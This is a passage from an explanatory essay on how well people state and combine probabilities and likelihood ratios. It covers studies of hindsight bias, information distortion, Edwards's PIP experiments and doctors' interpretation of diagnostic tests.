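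Asking questions separately tends to make people's beliefs less consistent, presumably because they no longer have all of them in mind at once, but it doesn't always make much difference. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, showed people statements about a fictional person, either one at a time in random order or paired as the premise and conclusion of an argument. In both formats, answers were generally coherent more often than chance would produce. The main exception was the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than part of it. Pairing the statements did not eliminate it.

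This test was easier to pass than agreement with Bayes' theorem, because a prior and a likelihood ratio allow only one posterior. Someone who gave 60% to "p" was coherent if they gave anything from 60% to 100% to "p or q", and a random answer would fall in that range 40% of the time. The people who saw the statements separately also finished in about four minutes on average, so they had little time to forget.

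Collins and colleagues found a larger benefit, with error falling by up to 38.0%, in problems about two species of turtle with different genes. Some of the 2,858 participants received priors and likelihoods and worked out the remaining probabilities, while others worked in the opposite direction. The correct answers followed from the numbers supplied, so coherent answers were nearly always correct, and the weighting mostly favoured people who could do the calculation. When an analyst has to judge the likelihoods, a coherent answer can still be wrong.

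Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With the heaviest weighting, the formula treated them as experts, which made some large groups less accurate. A person who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon can also be coherent. The problem is worse for likelihood ratios, because any ratio can be part of a coherent set. Starting from 10%, a person can state a ratio of 9 and a posterior of 50%, or a ratio of 1/3 and a posterior of 3.6%. Both sets are consistent with Bayes' theorem, although the two ratios imply that the evidence points in opposite directions.

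Coherence on one topic was also only weakly related to accuracy on another. In the general-knowledge data, weighting students by their coherence on the other topics improved accuracy a little when the statements were spread out and hardly at all when they were together. So even if an analyst's numbers usually agree, that doesn't show that a particular likelihood ratio is sound.

### Two ways to weigh the same evidence

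The comparisons so far treat a mismatch as a sign that the person is mistaken about their own beliefs. Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, reject the underlying assumption that people already have exact probabilities in their heads. They think people construct a probability by doing a thought experiment, and that different thought experiments can give different results. For instance, you could estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day from the number of chickens and how often they lay, or from the number of people and how many eggs they eat. Most people would do better with the second method because they know more about how many eggs people eat than about how often chickens lay.

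Shafer and Tversky describe two ways to judge a probability. In a total-evidence design, the person bases every judgment on all the evidence at once. In a conditioning design, they set some evidence aside, judge a prior from the rest, and then use Bayes' theorem to bring that evidence back in. In the opening example, the person's 25% comes from a conditioning design and their 50% from a direct judgment of all the evidence. On this view, the person has two arguments and has to decide which is better, because neither number is their real belief.

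A total-evidence design works well when someone understands what causes the outcome or remembers many similar cases. Shafer and Tversky describe a spectator at a long swimming race. Curt, who swims for her university, is ahead but going much faster than usual. She knows the sport and thinks there is an 80% chance that he will keep up his pace, a 15% chance that he will slow down and a 5% chance that he will collapse near the end. She judges his chance of winning in each case and combines the results to get an overall chance of 87%. This takes several judgments, but it is still a total-evidence design because she uses everything she knows in each one. She would find it much harder to judge how probable such a fast start was if Curt was going to win, and how probable it was if he was going to lose.

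A conditioning design is more useful when the evidence is varied, or when one striking item might lead people to overlook the rest. Shafer and Tversky mention a company that expected high demand for a new product but changed its forecast to low demand after a slightly unfavourable market test, although such tests had been unreliable before. If the company had set the test aside, it would have had to judge demand without the result, then decide how much the test should count.

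Shafer and Tversky worked through a longer example, using an article about fossils from East Turkana in Kenya. The skulls were of three types, and the question was whether they came from one, two or three species. Because a general theory held that only one such species could survive at a time, they gave a single species a prior of 75%. They gave three species 10% and divided the remaining 15% among three two-species hypotheses. They then judged that the great differences between the skulls were 100 times more probable with three species than with one. They assigned the same ratio to the absence of two of the types from sites in the Far East. Together these ratios reduced the probability of a single species from 75% to 0.06% and raised that of three species to 80%.

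Shafer and Tversky questioned whether they had reached the ratio of 100 by comparing two probabilities or in some other way, as a measure of how strong the argument felt. They also had little basis for dividing up the remaining prior probability. The exact ratios hardly affect the conclusion in this case. If every ratio of 100 were only 10, three species would still come out at 75%, and a single species at about 6%. But a person who uses "100" to mean "a very strong argument" could not rely on that number in a calculation where the answer was close.

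Shafer and Tversky say we should choose between designs by how convincing the whole analysis is, because we often can't check a probability against the truth. This is reasonable for questions about fossils, but people can easily end up preferring whichever method supports the conclusion they already like. When many questions have known outcomes, as in forecasting tournaments, people could instead try both methods and see which is more accurate.

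### Testing updates without judging the evidence

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for when researchers have a series of probabilities but don't know how strong the evidence was. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when a person is certain, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a person whose probability keeps moving up and down should, on average, be getting more certain.

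To see why, let p be the probability now and q the probability after the next piece of evidence. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian can't expect their next change in belief to go in a particular direction on average, because if they did, they should already have moved that way. So q equals p on average, and the expression averages zero.

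Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads. The table adds a second person, who says 70% after a first head instead of the correct 50%.

| Tosses | Bayesian's probabilities | Movement | Overreactor's probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 25%, 70%, 100% | 0.2925 |
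| Head, tail | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 25%, 70%, 0% | 0.6925 |
| Tail, head | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tail, tail | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.2775 |

The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which matches the Bayesian's average movement. The overreactor's average is 48% too high. But after two heads, the overreactor moved slightly less than the Bayesian, so a single series can easily mislead, and even a lot of movement in one series is weak evidence of a mistake. For a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, Augenblick and Rabin prove only that total movement above 2.07 has less than a 5% chance, although their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Eight swings of 50 percentage points would not quite reach 2.07. Augenblick and Rabin recommend pooling many series when using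 the more powerful version of the test.

Researchers can't use the test to find the likelihood ratio of any piece of evidence, or to tell which of a person's numbers was wrong. Too much movement could come from overrating the evidence or neglecting the prior, and too little from underrating the evidence or overweighting the prior. The two kinds of error can also cancel, and large random errors in the reported probabilities add movement. The test in effect measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so it can't detect any mistake a person makes when starting from exactly 50%; for example, someone who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, would pass.

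Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so the habit seems fairly stable. This excess movement is the opposite of what one would expect from the chip experiments. However, political news is often weak evidence, which people tend to overrate, and base-rate neglect would also make probabilities move too much.

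An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. These prices imply probabilities for the index's future value. Until a few weeks before an option expired, the probabilities moved back and forth even though uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, they moved by about the right amount or too little. The total over an option's whole life shows only that they moved too much, which hides this change.

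## Are stated updates reconstructed after the fact?

Suppose a forecaster gave a claim a probability of 10% in January and 40% in June. The odds rose from 1:9 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6 for whatever the forecaster learned in between. But if the forecaster now remembers the January figure as 25%, the remembered odds are 1:3, and the ratio seems to be only 2.

Misremembering the prior can make a stated likelihood ratio depend on the conclusion it is supposed to support. The same can happen when a person remembers the prior correctly but reads each new piece of evidence as favouring the view they already lean towards, or when they decide that 40% feels right and then choose a ratio that produces it. A coherence check may not reveal any of these problems.

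### Remembering an earlier probability

Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an earlier probability as closer to what one now knows or believes than it really was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes experiments on a closely related effect. Students read a passage of about 150 words on, for example, the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the passage. For others, the passage ended with a sentence announcing one of four outcomes, three of which were false. Everyone then judged how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students, with 20 in each group:

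| Outcome | Probability without a reported outcome | Probability when told it happened | Implied ratio of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

Across six versions of the experiment, covering four events, telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The average implied ratio was 1.96, but it should have been close to 1 because people were asked about what the passage showed. Fischhoff acknowledges that an outcome might teach people something about such wars, which would justify some increase.

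Knowing the outcome also changed how important each fact in the passage seemed. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. They gave it 4.28 if they had no outcome, 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had won. So when someone assesses old evidence after reaching a conclusion, the conclusion can affect how strong the evidence looks.

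Telling people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. Fischhoff gave another 80 students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their probabilities for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high on average, and their ratings of the individual facts still reflected what they had read. When students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

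These students had no earlier forecasts to remember. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people who had made them. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to repeat their earlier answers, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Finally, the students said which events they thought had happened.

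About two thirds of the students made more errors in the direction of hindsight bias than against it. About three quarters showed the bias for events they thought had happened, compared with 57% for events they thought had not. The bias also seemed to increase with time. For events they thought had happened, 67% showed it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities, which give these values:

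| Original probability | Remembered, if the event seemed to have happened | Remembered, if it seemed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

The 61% is the least certain figure, since few unlikely events happened, and some points on the graph rest on five or fewer answers. Ordinary forgetting also explains part of the change, since it pulls remembered numbers towards the middle. But forgetting alone can't explain why a forecast of 50% became 73% in one case and 39% in the other.

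Later research suggests that the average effect is fairly small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. Both found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, which are less like forecasting than the questions about Nixon's trips were. Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025.

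When a prior is low, a small error in remembering it can substantially change the implied likelihood ratio. A move from 2% to 10% implies a ratio of 5.4. If the person misremembers the 2% as 5%, an error of only three percentage points, the implied ratio falls to 2.1.

### Forgetting a change of mind

In most hindsight studies, participants learn how things turned out. Forecasters often revise their opinions without learning the outcome, so studies of people who have only changed their minds are closer to the forecasters' situation.

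In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their views on bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. The students later discussed the issue in small groups that shared the same view, except for one member who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the other side. Many students moved towards that member's position. When they tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to their new views than to what they had first said. Other researchers have found similar errors in people's memories of their political opinions and of how satisfied they were with a partner. This line of work goes back at least to Bem and McConnell in 1970.

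Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested beliefs about a factual question, which makes their study more relevant to likelihood ratios. They chose 128 students who firmly believed or firmly disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to 11 weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words presenting the research on one side of the question. They then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. On the scale used for the averages, 1 is the firmest conviction on the student's original side, 5 is unsure and 9 is complete conviction on the other side.

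| Text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| For the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Students who read the opposing text moved by 1.79 points but remembered moving by only 0.44, so they failed to recall about three quarters of the change. That may overstate the bias a little, because Wolfe and Williams selected students with extreme answers, which would probably have drifted towards the middle anyway. Answers drifted that way even among students who read a text that agreed with them. If we subtract that group's changes, students who read the opposing text still failed to recall about two thirds of the remaining movement. The students also gave their current belief immediately before recalling the old one, which may have influenced what they wrote.

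Students who understood or remembered the text better were no better at recalling their earlier belief. A second experiment, with 117 students, had similar results.

The nine-point scale doesn't measure odds, so applying the result to odds gives only a rough illustration. If the forecaster who went from 10% to 40% forgot three quarters of the change in log odds, they would remember starting at about 30% and report a ratio of 1.6 instead of 6.

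The error could also go the other way. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct an old attitude from their present one and a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. Most of the time they assume they have stayed the same, but someone who thinks of themselves as a convert may assume a large change. If they remember the 10% as 5%, the ratio becomes about 13.

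Misremembering the prior distorts a likelihood ratio only if the person uses the prior to work it out. Someone who judges the evidence directly doesn't need to remember what they used to think, but their present opinion can still influence that judgment.

### Reading new evidence to suit the current view

*Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) reviews research on a bias in which people judge each new piece of information as more favourable to the option they already favour. In one study, people considering an investment in a resort hotel received information about it one item at a time. After each item, they judged how diagnostic it was and then gave a new probability that the hotel would fail. Those leaning towards investing judged the next item as more favourable to investing, and those leaning against it judged the next item as less favourable.

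The study asked people to judge the evidence itself, so the bias affects the same judgement that people report when they state a likelihood ratio. Suppose ten items are all worthless as evidence, but a person treats each one as favouring whichever side they currently think more likely, by a factor of 1.2. Someone who starts at 60% will finish at about 90%, while someone who starts at 40% will finish at about 10%. Both have seen the same items, and both may be sincere about every ratio. If they then exchange lists of ratios, the lists will reflect their starting opinions but look like independent evidence.

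Researchers have found information distortion in auditors, entrepreneurs, doctors, prospective jurors and sales representatives as well as students. It increases with a person's commitment to the leading option. If contrary evidence is strong enough to put the other option ahead, people usually begin distorting in favour of the new leader. They could therefore give the same piece of evidence a different likelihood ratio depending on when they see it.

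People don't seem to notice that they are doing this. When researchers explained the bias to participants and asked how much it had affected the decision they had just made, the participants' estimates barely correlated with the measured amount. Paying people for accuracy made the distortion worse, even when part of the payment was for judging each item accurately. The researchers suggested that the prospect of money put people in a good mood, which increased the distortion.

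Russo attributes the distortion to people's desire for new information to fit what they already believe. He suggests that the classic experiments did not reveal it because three blue balls and seven green ones can't be seen as anything else. People could still disagree about how strong that evidence is, but most real evidence leaves much more room for interpretation. For example, a study of research biologists found that when data contradicted their hypothesis, one of the first explanations they considered was a mistake in collecting the data.

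Earlier evidence can be a good reason to judge an item differently, for example if two reports overlap or a source has already been wrong several times. But unless one of the hypotheses is a catch-all, a likelihood ratio should not change just because one hypothesis currently seems more probable.

Forecasters don't usually give ratios, so this bias would be hard to see in their published probabilities. Russo asks whether requiring forecasters to give a ratio for each piece of news would reveal it. He also worries about cases where the best-informed judges are committed to one answer. For example, a drug company deciding whether to develop a new drug may have to rely on the scientists who discovered it to say how promising the results are.

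### Choosing a ratio to reach a total

A person may also reach a conclusion first and choose the ratio afterwards. This need not be dishonest, since judging all the evidence together may well be the best way to reach a probability. But if a forecaster who has moved from 10% to 40% in this way says that a particular report had a ratio of 6, because that is the ratio that turns 10% into 40%, the ratio adds no information to the two probabilities.

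A reconstructed update can also credit one item with the effect of several. Perhaps the report deserved a ratio of 2, and the forecaster's other reading in the same months deserved a combined ratio of 3. If the forecaster attributes the whole change to the report, the stated ratio will be 6. A colleague who has already accounted for the other reading and multiplies by 6 will count it twice.

Edwards expected this to be a problem for PIP, his system in which people judge ratios and a computer multiplies them. If experts could see the computer's running result, they might adjust their ratios until the result looked right. They would then be judging the result themselves, which PIP was supposed to prevent.

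To test this, he brought back eleven of the students from his simulation of the world in 1975. They worked through nine scenarios, most of which the experimenters had revised to include stronger evidence. For each report, every student set five levers to show the likelihood ratio of each kind of war against peace, and a screen above the levers responded as the levers moved.

For five of the students, the screen showed what the current report would imply if all the hypotheses had started equally probable. For the other six, it started with 10% for each kind of war and 50% for peace, then combined those figures with all the ratios the student had given so far. As these six moved a lever, they could watch the combined probabilities change and decide where to stop.

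The two groups agreed well about which way the evidence pointed, with a correlation of 0.91 between their final log odds. But the final log odds of the students who could see the total moved only about 0.65 times as far as the other group's. When the other group multiplied the odds by 100, these students multiplied them by about 20. In the main simulation, students who judged the odds directly had moved 0.42 times as far as PIP, so showing people the total seems to have made PIP behave more like direct judgment.

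Most of the difference came from ratios between 1.1 and 2, in either direction. Over 2,700 judgments each, students who could not see the total gave about 278 such ratios on average, compared with about 203 for those who could. One erratic student who could see the total made the difference between the groups look smaller, because he gave 113 of his group's 136 ratios above 2.5. Without him, his group would have averaged about 5 ratios above 2.5 per student, compared with 14 in the group that could not see the total.

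Edwards concluded that the students were to some extent setting the levers to produce the total they wanted. This is plausible and fits the finding that people are reluctant to report extreme odds. But the groups were very small, and the students varied greatly. Those who saw the total each gave between 40 and 462 ratios beyond 1.1 in either direction, and those who did not see it each gave between 60 and 470. The difference between the groups might therefore have come from which students happened to be in each.

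The experiment also had no correct answers, so it can't show that hiding the total made the ratios more accurate. Perhaps seeing the total stopped some students from exaggerating. Here it made people more cautious, but someone who wanted an extreme conclusion could just as easily adjust their ratios to reach it.

### Did ratios depend on the current odds?

The main simulation provides some evidence against both information distortion and working backwards. For each of the 34 students, Edwards fitted a line relating the logarithm of the ratio for a report to the logarithm of the odds just before it. A positive slope would suggest that the student was judging reports to suit the leading hypothesis, and a negative slope that the student was holding back the total odds. The slopes ranged from −0.147 to 0.082, but 28 were between −0.03 and 0.03. They were closest to zero in the group that judged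 ratios, which had no display of the running odds.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only the eight students in that group stated ratios, and unlike most people who state ratios, they had learned to ignore how likely the wars were.

A slope of −0.03 also matters more than it sounds. A student loses 3% of the accumulated log odds with every report, so after 60 more reports a piece of evidence keeps only about 16% of its original weight. If the evidence were spread evenly over 60 reports, a slope of about −0.016 would be enough to reduce the final movement to 65%, a reduction as large as the whole effect of showing the running total.

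The slopes could hide some holding back too. In a scenario with a lot of evidence for war, the odds on war tend to be high by the time a new report arrives, and that report is more likely to favour war. Even a student who ignored the odds would then have a positive slope, which could cancel out a negative slope from holding back. The simulation makes it unlikely that most of the students' ratios depended strongly on their current odds, but it does not rule out a dependence large enough to matter over many reports.

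### Which safeguards work?

The simplest protection against misremembering a prior is to write it down, as *Hindsight bias*, a forum post on the subject, recommends. A written record replaces memory, so it can help even if memory doesn't improve. This matters because Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. But the forecaster has to look at the record, since having stated a forecast did not seem to protect people in the Nixon study. They showed the bias about as often as students who had made no forecasts and had to say what they would have predicted.

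The drawback of looking up the prior is that anyone who sees both 10% and 40% can work out that a ratio of 6 connects them. It would be better for the person to judge the evidence before seeing the recorded prior or giving a new probability.

The most successful remedy for information distortion that Russo describes is to judge the evidence in advance. In a study by Carlson and Pearo, people who had already evaluated an item outside the context of a decision showed almost no distortion when the same item came up during one. A forecaster could do something similar by stating ratios for a future event. Suppose they say the event has a 40% chance of happening if a hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. This commits them to a ratio of 4 if the event happens and 60/90, or about 0.67, if it doesn't. They can't then treat both outcomes as support for the hypothesis without contradicting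 their earlier numbers.

This may not work as well for forecasters as it did for Carlson and Pearo's participants, who had no decision in mind when they judged the items. A forecaster who has favoured a hypothesis for years may already be biased when choosing the 40% and the 10%. Much important evidence is also impossible to foresee. In those cases, someone who doesn't know the forecaster's current odds could judge the evidence instead. Hiding the running total from PIP's experts was a limited version of this, because they could still form their own impression of which hypothesis was ahead.

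Presenting all the evidence at once also reduces distortion, probably because people have less chance to form a preference along the way. To do this, forecasters, whose evidence may arrive over months, would have to save up reports and judge them together, although they would still start with any opinion they already had.

Russo reports that groups did not distort new information as long as some members favoured one option and some the other. Once all the members favoured the same option, they distorted it considerably more than individuals did. A forecaster who wants a second opinion on a likelihood ratio would therefore do better to ask someone who doubts the conclusion, since like-minded colleagues could make the ratio worse.

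## How well do doctors judge the strength of diagnostic evidence?

Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a diplomatic recall or a politician's speech, but researchers can measure the ratio for a medical test. They give the test to a large group, use a more reliable method to find out who has the disease, and count the results. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. These two figures give a likelihood ratio for each result:

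- positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90%/1%), and a negative result has a ratio of about 0.1 (10%/99%). If a patient has a 10% chance of having the disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 91% and a negative one lowers it to about 1%.

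A doctor can get the probability of disease after a test result wrong by misjudging the strength of the test, starting from the wrong prior, or combining the two badly. A doctor who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at another.

### Combining a result with the prior

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They had to estimate the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test detects every case, the likelihood ratio is 100/5, or 20, and the answer is about 2%. Only 11 people gave that answer, while 27 said 95%. Manrai and colleagues asked 61 people at a Boston hospital the same question in 2014, and 14 were right, while 27 said 95%.

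Larger surveys have had the same result. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave a version of the question to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about nine in ten of them doctors. The median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 doctors in Istanbul, who also typically answered 95% to a similar question.

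Moving from one in 1,000 to 95% implies a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, but these doctors probably didn't think the test was that strong. As in the cab problem, either ignoring the prior or confusing two conditional probabilities would produce the same answer.

David Eddy's figures from 1982 are clearer evidence of confusion between the probabilities. He gave doctors the mammogram problem described earlier, with a sensitivity of 79% instead of 80%. The correct answer is still just under 8%, but 95 of 100 doctors said about 75%. Doctors who ignored the prior but used the correct likelihood ratio of 8.2 would have answered 89%, whereas 75% is closer to the test's sensitivity of 79%. However, Eddy's survey was informal, and he did not specify which doctors he asked.

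Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies of doctors, students and other health workers. In the 13 studies that reported how many people combined the numbers correctly, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Most people overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In a study that asked only about a negative result, 56% thought the disease was more likely after the test than before it. (Natural frequencies helped health workers, as they help other people.)

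### Estimating the prior

These questions supply the prior, but doctors usually have to estimate it from a patient's history and symptoms. In *An Evaluation of Clinicians' Subjective Prior Probability Estimates*, Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986) asked 104 clinicians for such estimates in seven written cases. Even in the case with the narrowest range, the estimates ran from 2% to 82%. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 10, used correctly, would raise those two estimates to 17% and 98%. In *Generating pre-test probabilities*, Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues (2004) also found wide disagreement when they asked Australian and English doctors about heart disease, blood clots and stroke.

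Morgan and colleagues described four patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. One patient was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors who was due for a mammogram. The table gives the median answer, followed by the range that published evidence supports.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
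|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median estimate is too high, including those made before any test. The Istanbul doctors' estimates were also higher than the evidence supported in all six scenarios, and the largest overestimate was for cervical cancer before testing.

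We can estimate how much of the error after a positive result came from the prior by correcting one number at a time. The third column below combines the practitioners' median prior with the measured likelihood ratio. The fourth combines the correct prior with the median ratio implied by their answers. Both use the midpoint where the evidence gives a range.

| Disease | Median answer | With the ratio corrected | With the prior corrected | Evidence |
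|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 95% | 91% | 71% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 50% | 55% | 10% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 70% | 21% | 37% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 80% | 69% | 4% | 0–8.3% |

For three of the four diseases, correcting the prior removes most of the error, and correcting the ratio removes little or none of it. This supports Morgan and colleagues' conclusion that the prior was the main problem. The exception is the stress test, where the ratio contributed more to the error.

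Some of the errors in the prior may be disagreements about what counts as an infection. The patient in the urinary scenario had foul-smelling urine but no pain. Bacteria in the urine without symptoms no longer count as an infection that needs treatment, but doctors adopted this distinction only gradually. A practitioner who gave a high figure may have been estimating the chance of finding bacteria rather than the chance of infection.

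### Do doctors know how strong a test is?

Few doctors are familiar with likelihood ratios. In one of the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, 17% of health workers could define the ratio for a positive result, while 76% could define sensitivity and 80% specificity. In another, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood the standard measures of a test's accuracy, but only one could define any of them in an interview. Still, a doctor could judge well how much a positive X-ray matters without knowing any of these terms.

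Morgan and colleagues looked for this sense by calculating each practitioner's implied ratios. These are the medians:

| Test | Positive result, implied | Positive result, measured | Negative result, implied | Negative result, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mammogram | 44 | 13–33 | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Exercise stress test | 21 | 2.0–2.7 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
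| Urine culture | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Several of the medians are close to the measured values, but individuals varied widely. For a positive urine culture, a quarter of the fully trained doctors had an implied ratio below 3 and another quarter had one above 147. Some of the largest ratios come from people who answered 100%. The researchers changed these answers to 99.9% to calculate odds, so a person who went from 80% to 100% got a ratio of 250.

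The median practitioner treated a negative mammogram as no evidence, although it should reduce the odds of cancer by a factor of at least four. For a positive stress test, the median answer was 70%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 21 given the prior of 10%. That ratio is about nine times too high, but this may not mean that practitioners overrated the test, because someone who knew the ratio was about 2.3 and ignored the prior would also answer 70%. The same explanation fails for the mammogram, where ignoring the prior would give about 96% instead of 50%. We can't tell from implied ratios alone what practitioners believed about either test.

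*Bayesian clinical reasoning* (2008) describes a more direct comparison. Fifty clinicians on a tropical medicine course estimated the sensitivity and specificity of tests, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate likelihood ratios. The clinicians also rated the strength of the tests using five categories, from "useless" to "very strong". The researchers compared both sets of answers with values from a diagnostic program called Kabisa.

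The likelihood ratios for positive results were typically about 12 times too low when they came from sensitivity and specificity, but only about 1.5 times too low when they came from the categories. For negative results, the ratios from sensitivity and specificity were about 2.5 times too high, which again made the tests seem too weak, while the ratios from the categories made the tests seem slightly too strong.

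A small mistake about specificity can cause an error of this size. For the test at the start of this section, a doctor who remembers the specificity as 88% instead of 99% will calculate a ratio of 7.5 instead of 90. Someone choosing a category can skip this calculation. But having only five categories also limits how wrong an answer can be, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the clinicians could have stated accurate numerical ratios.

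Although these clinicians underrated positive results, they then overestimated the probability of disease, by a factor of about 17 for real diseases. Schneider's nurses made the opposite error, giving final odds far lower than their own ratios implied. The clinicians did no better with diseases they knew than with invented ones, so lack of medical knowledge can't have been the main reason for their errors. Forty percent of them said they didn't know how to calculate a probability from sensitivity and specificity.

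### A computer with doctors' estimates

The psychologists who designed PIP wanted people to judge the evidence and a computer to do the arithmetic. In the early 1970s, surgeons and computer scientists in Leeds tested this idea against data from real patients. Tim de Dombal and his colleagues had written a program for people who arrived at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A research assistant entered each patient's history and examination findings, and the program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including pain with no specific cause. Surgery usually revealed the correct diagnosis. In a 1972 trial with 304 patients, the program was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who had seen each patient.

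The program's probabilities came from the records of earlier patients. Collecting these records took a lot of work, and several researchers at the time thought that experienced doctors could estimate the probabilities instead. Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues therefore ran the program on clinicians' estimates and compared the results with those based on patient records. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program performed significantly worse with the estimates, and that the team concluded it still needed large surveys of real patients.

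This is strong evidence that the doctors' estimates were inaccurate, because the computer combined the probabilities in both cases, so misaggregation could not have caused the difference. The doctors also worked in a field where they saw many patients and often learned the true diagnosis. However, they were estimating separate probabilities, which Edwards's team had found harder than judging ratios. Their estimates could still be useful, since a program that uses them could do worse than one that uses patient records but better than a doctor working alone.

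Even measured ratios can be wrong at another hospital. De Dombal's team found that doctors interpreted some symptoms and signs quite differently, so they removed those from the program and defined the others carefully. Hasman reports that the problem returned when other hospitals adopted the program, because their doctors used the same terms in different ways. If doctors at one hospital record a tender abdomen only when the patient flinches, while those at another record it for any discomfort, the finding will be stronger evidence at the first hospital. The hospitals also received different mixes of patients, which changed the priors.

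### Experience, feedback and teaching

Experience alone doesn't seem to make doctors better at these problems. In Whiting and colleagues' review, two studies found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In a third study, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the final probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Two studies found that doctors with research experience did better. These results are mostly about combining numbers, which doctors rarely practise at work.

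In Morgan and colleagues' study, fully trained doctors gave median priors closer to the evidence-based values than trainees did for breast cancer (2% against 5%) and heart disease (5% against 10%), but further from them for pneumonia. Their implied likelihood ratios were no more accurate overall. For a positive mammogram, the median implied ratio was 55 for the fully trained doctors and 36 for the trainees, while the measured ratio is at most 33.

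One likely reason is that ordinary practice gives doctors little of the feedback they would need. To learn a test's false-positive rate from experience, a doctor would have to follow up many healthy patients and keep count of their results.

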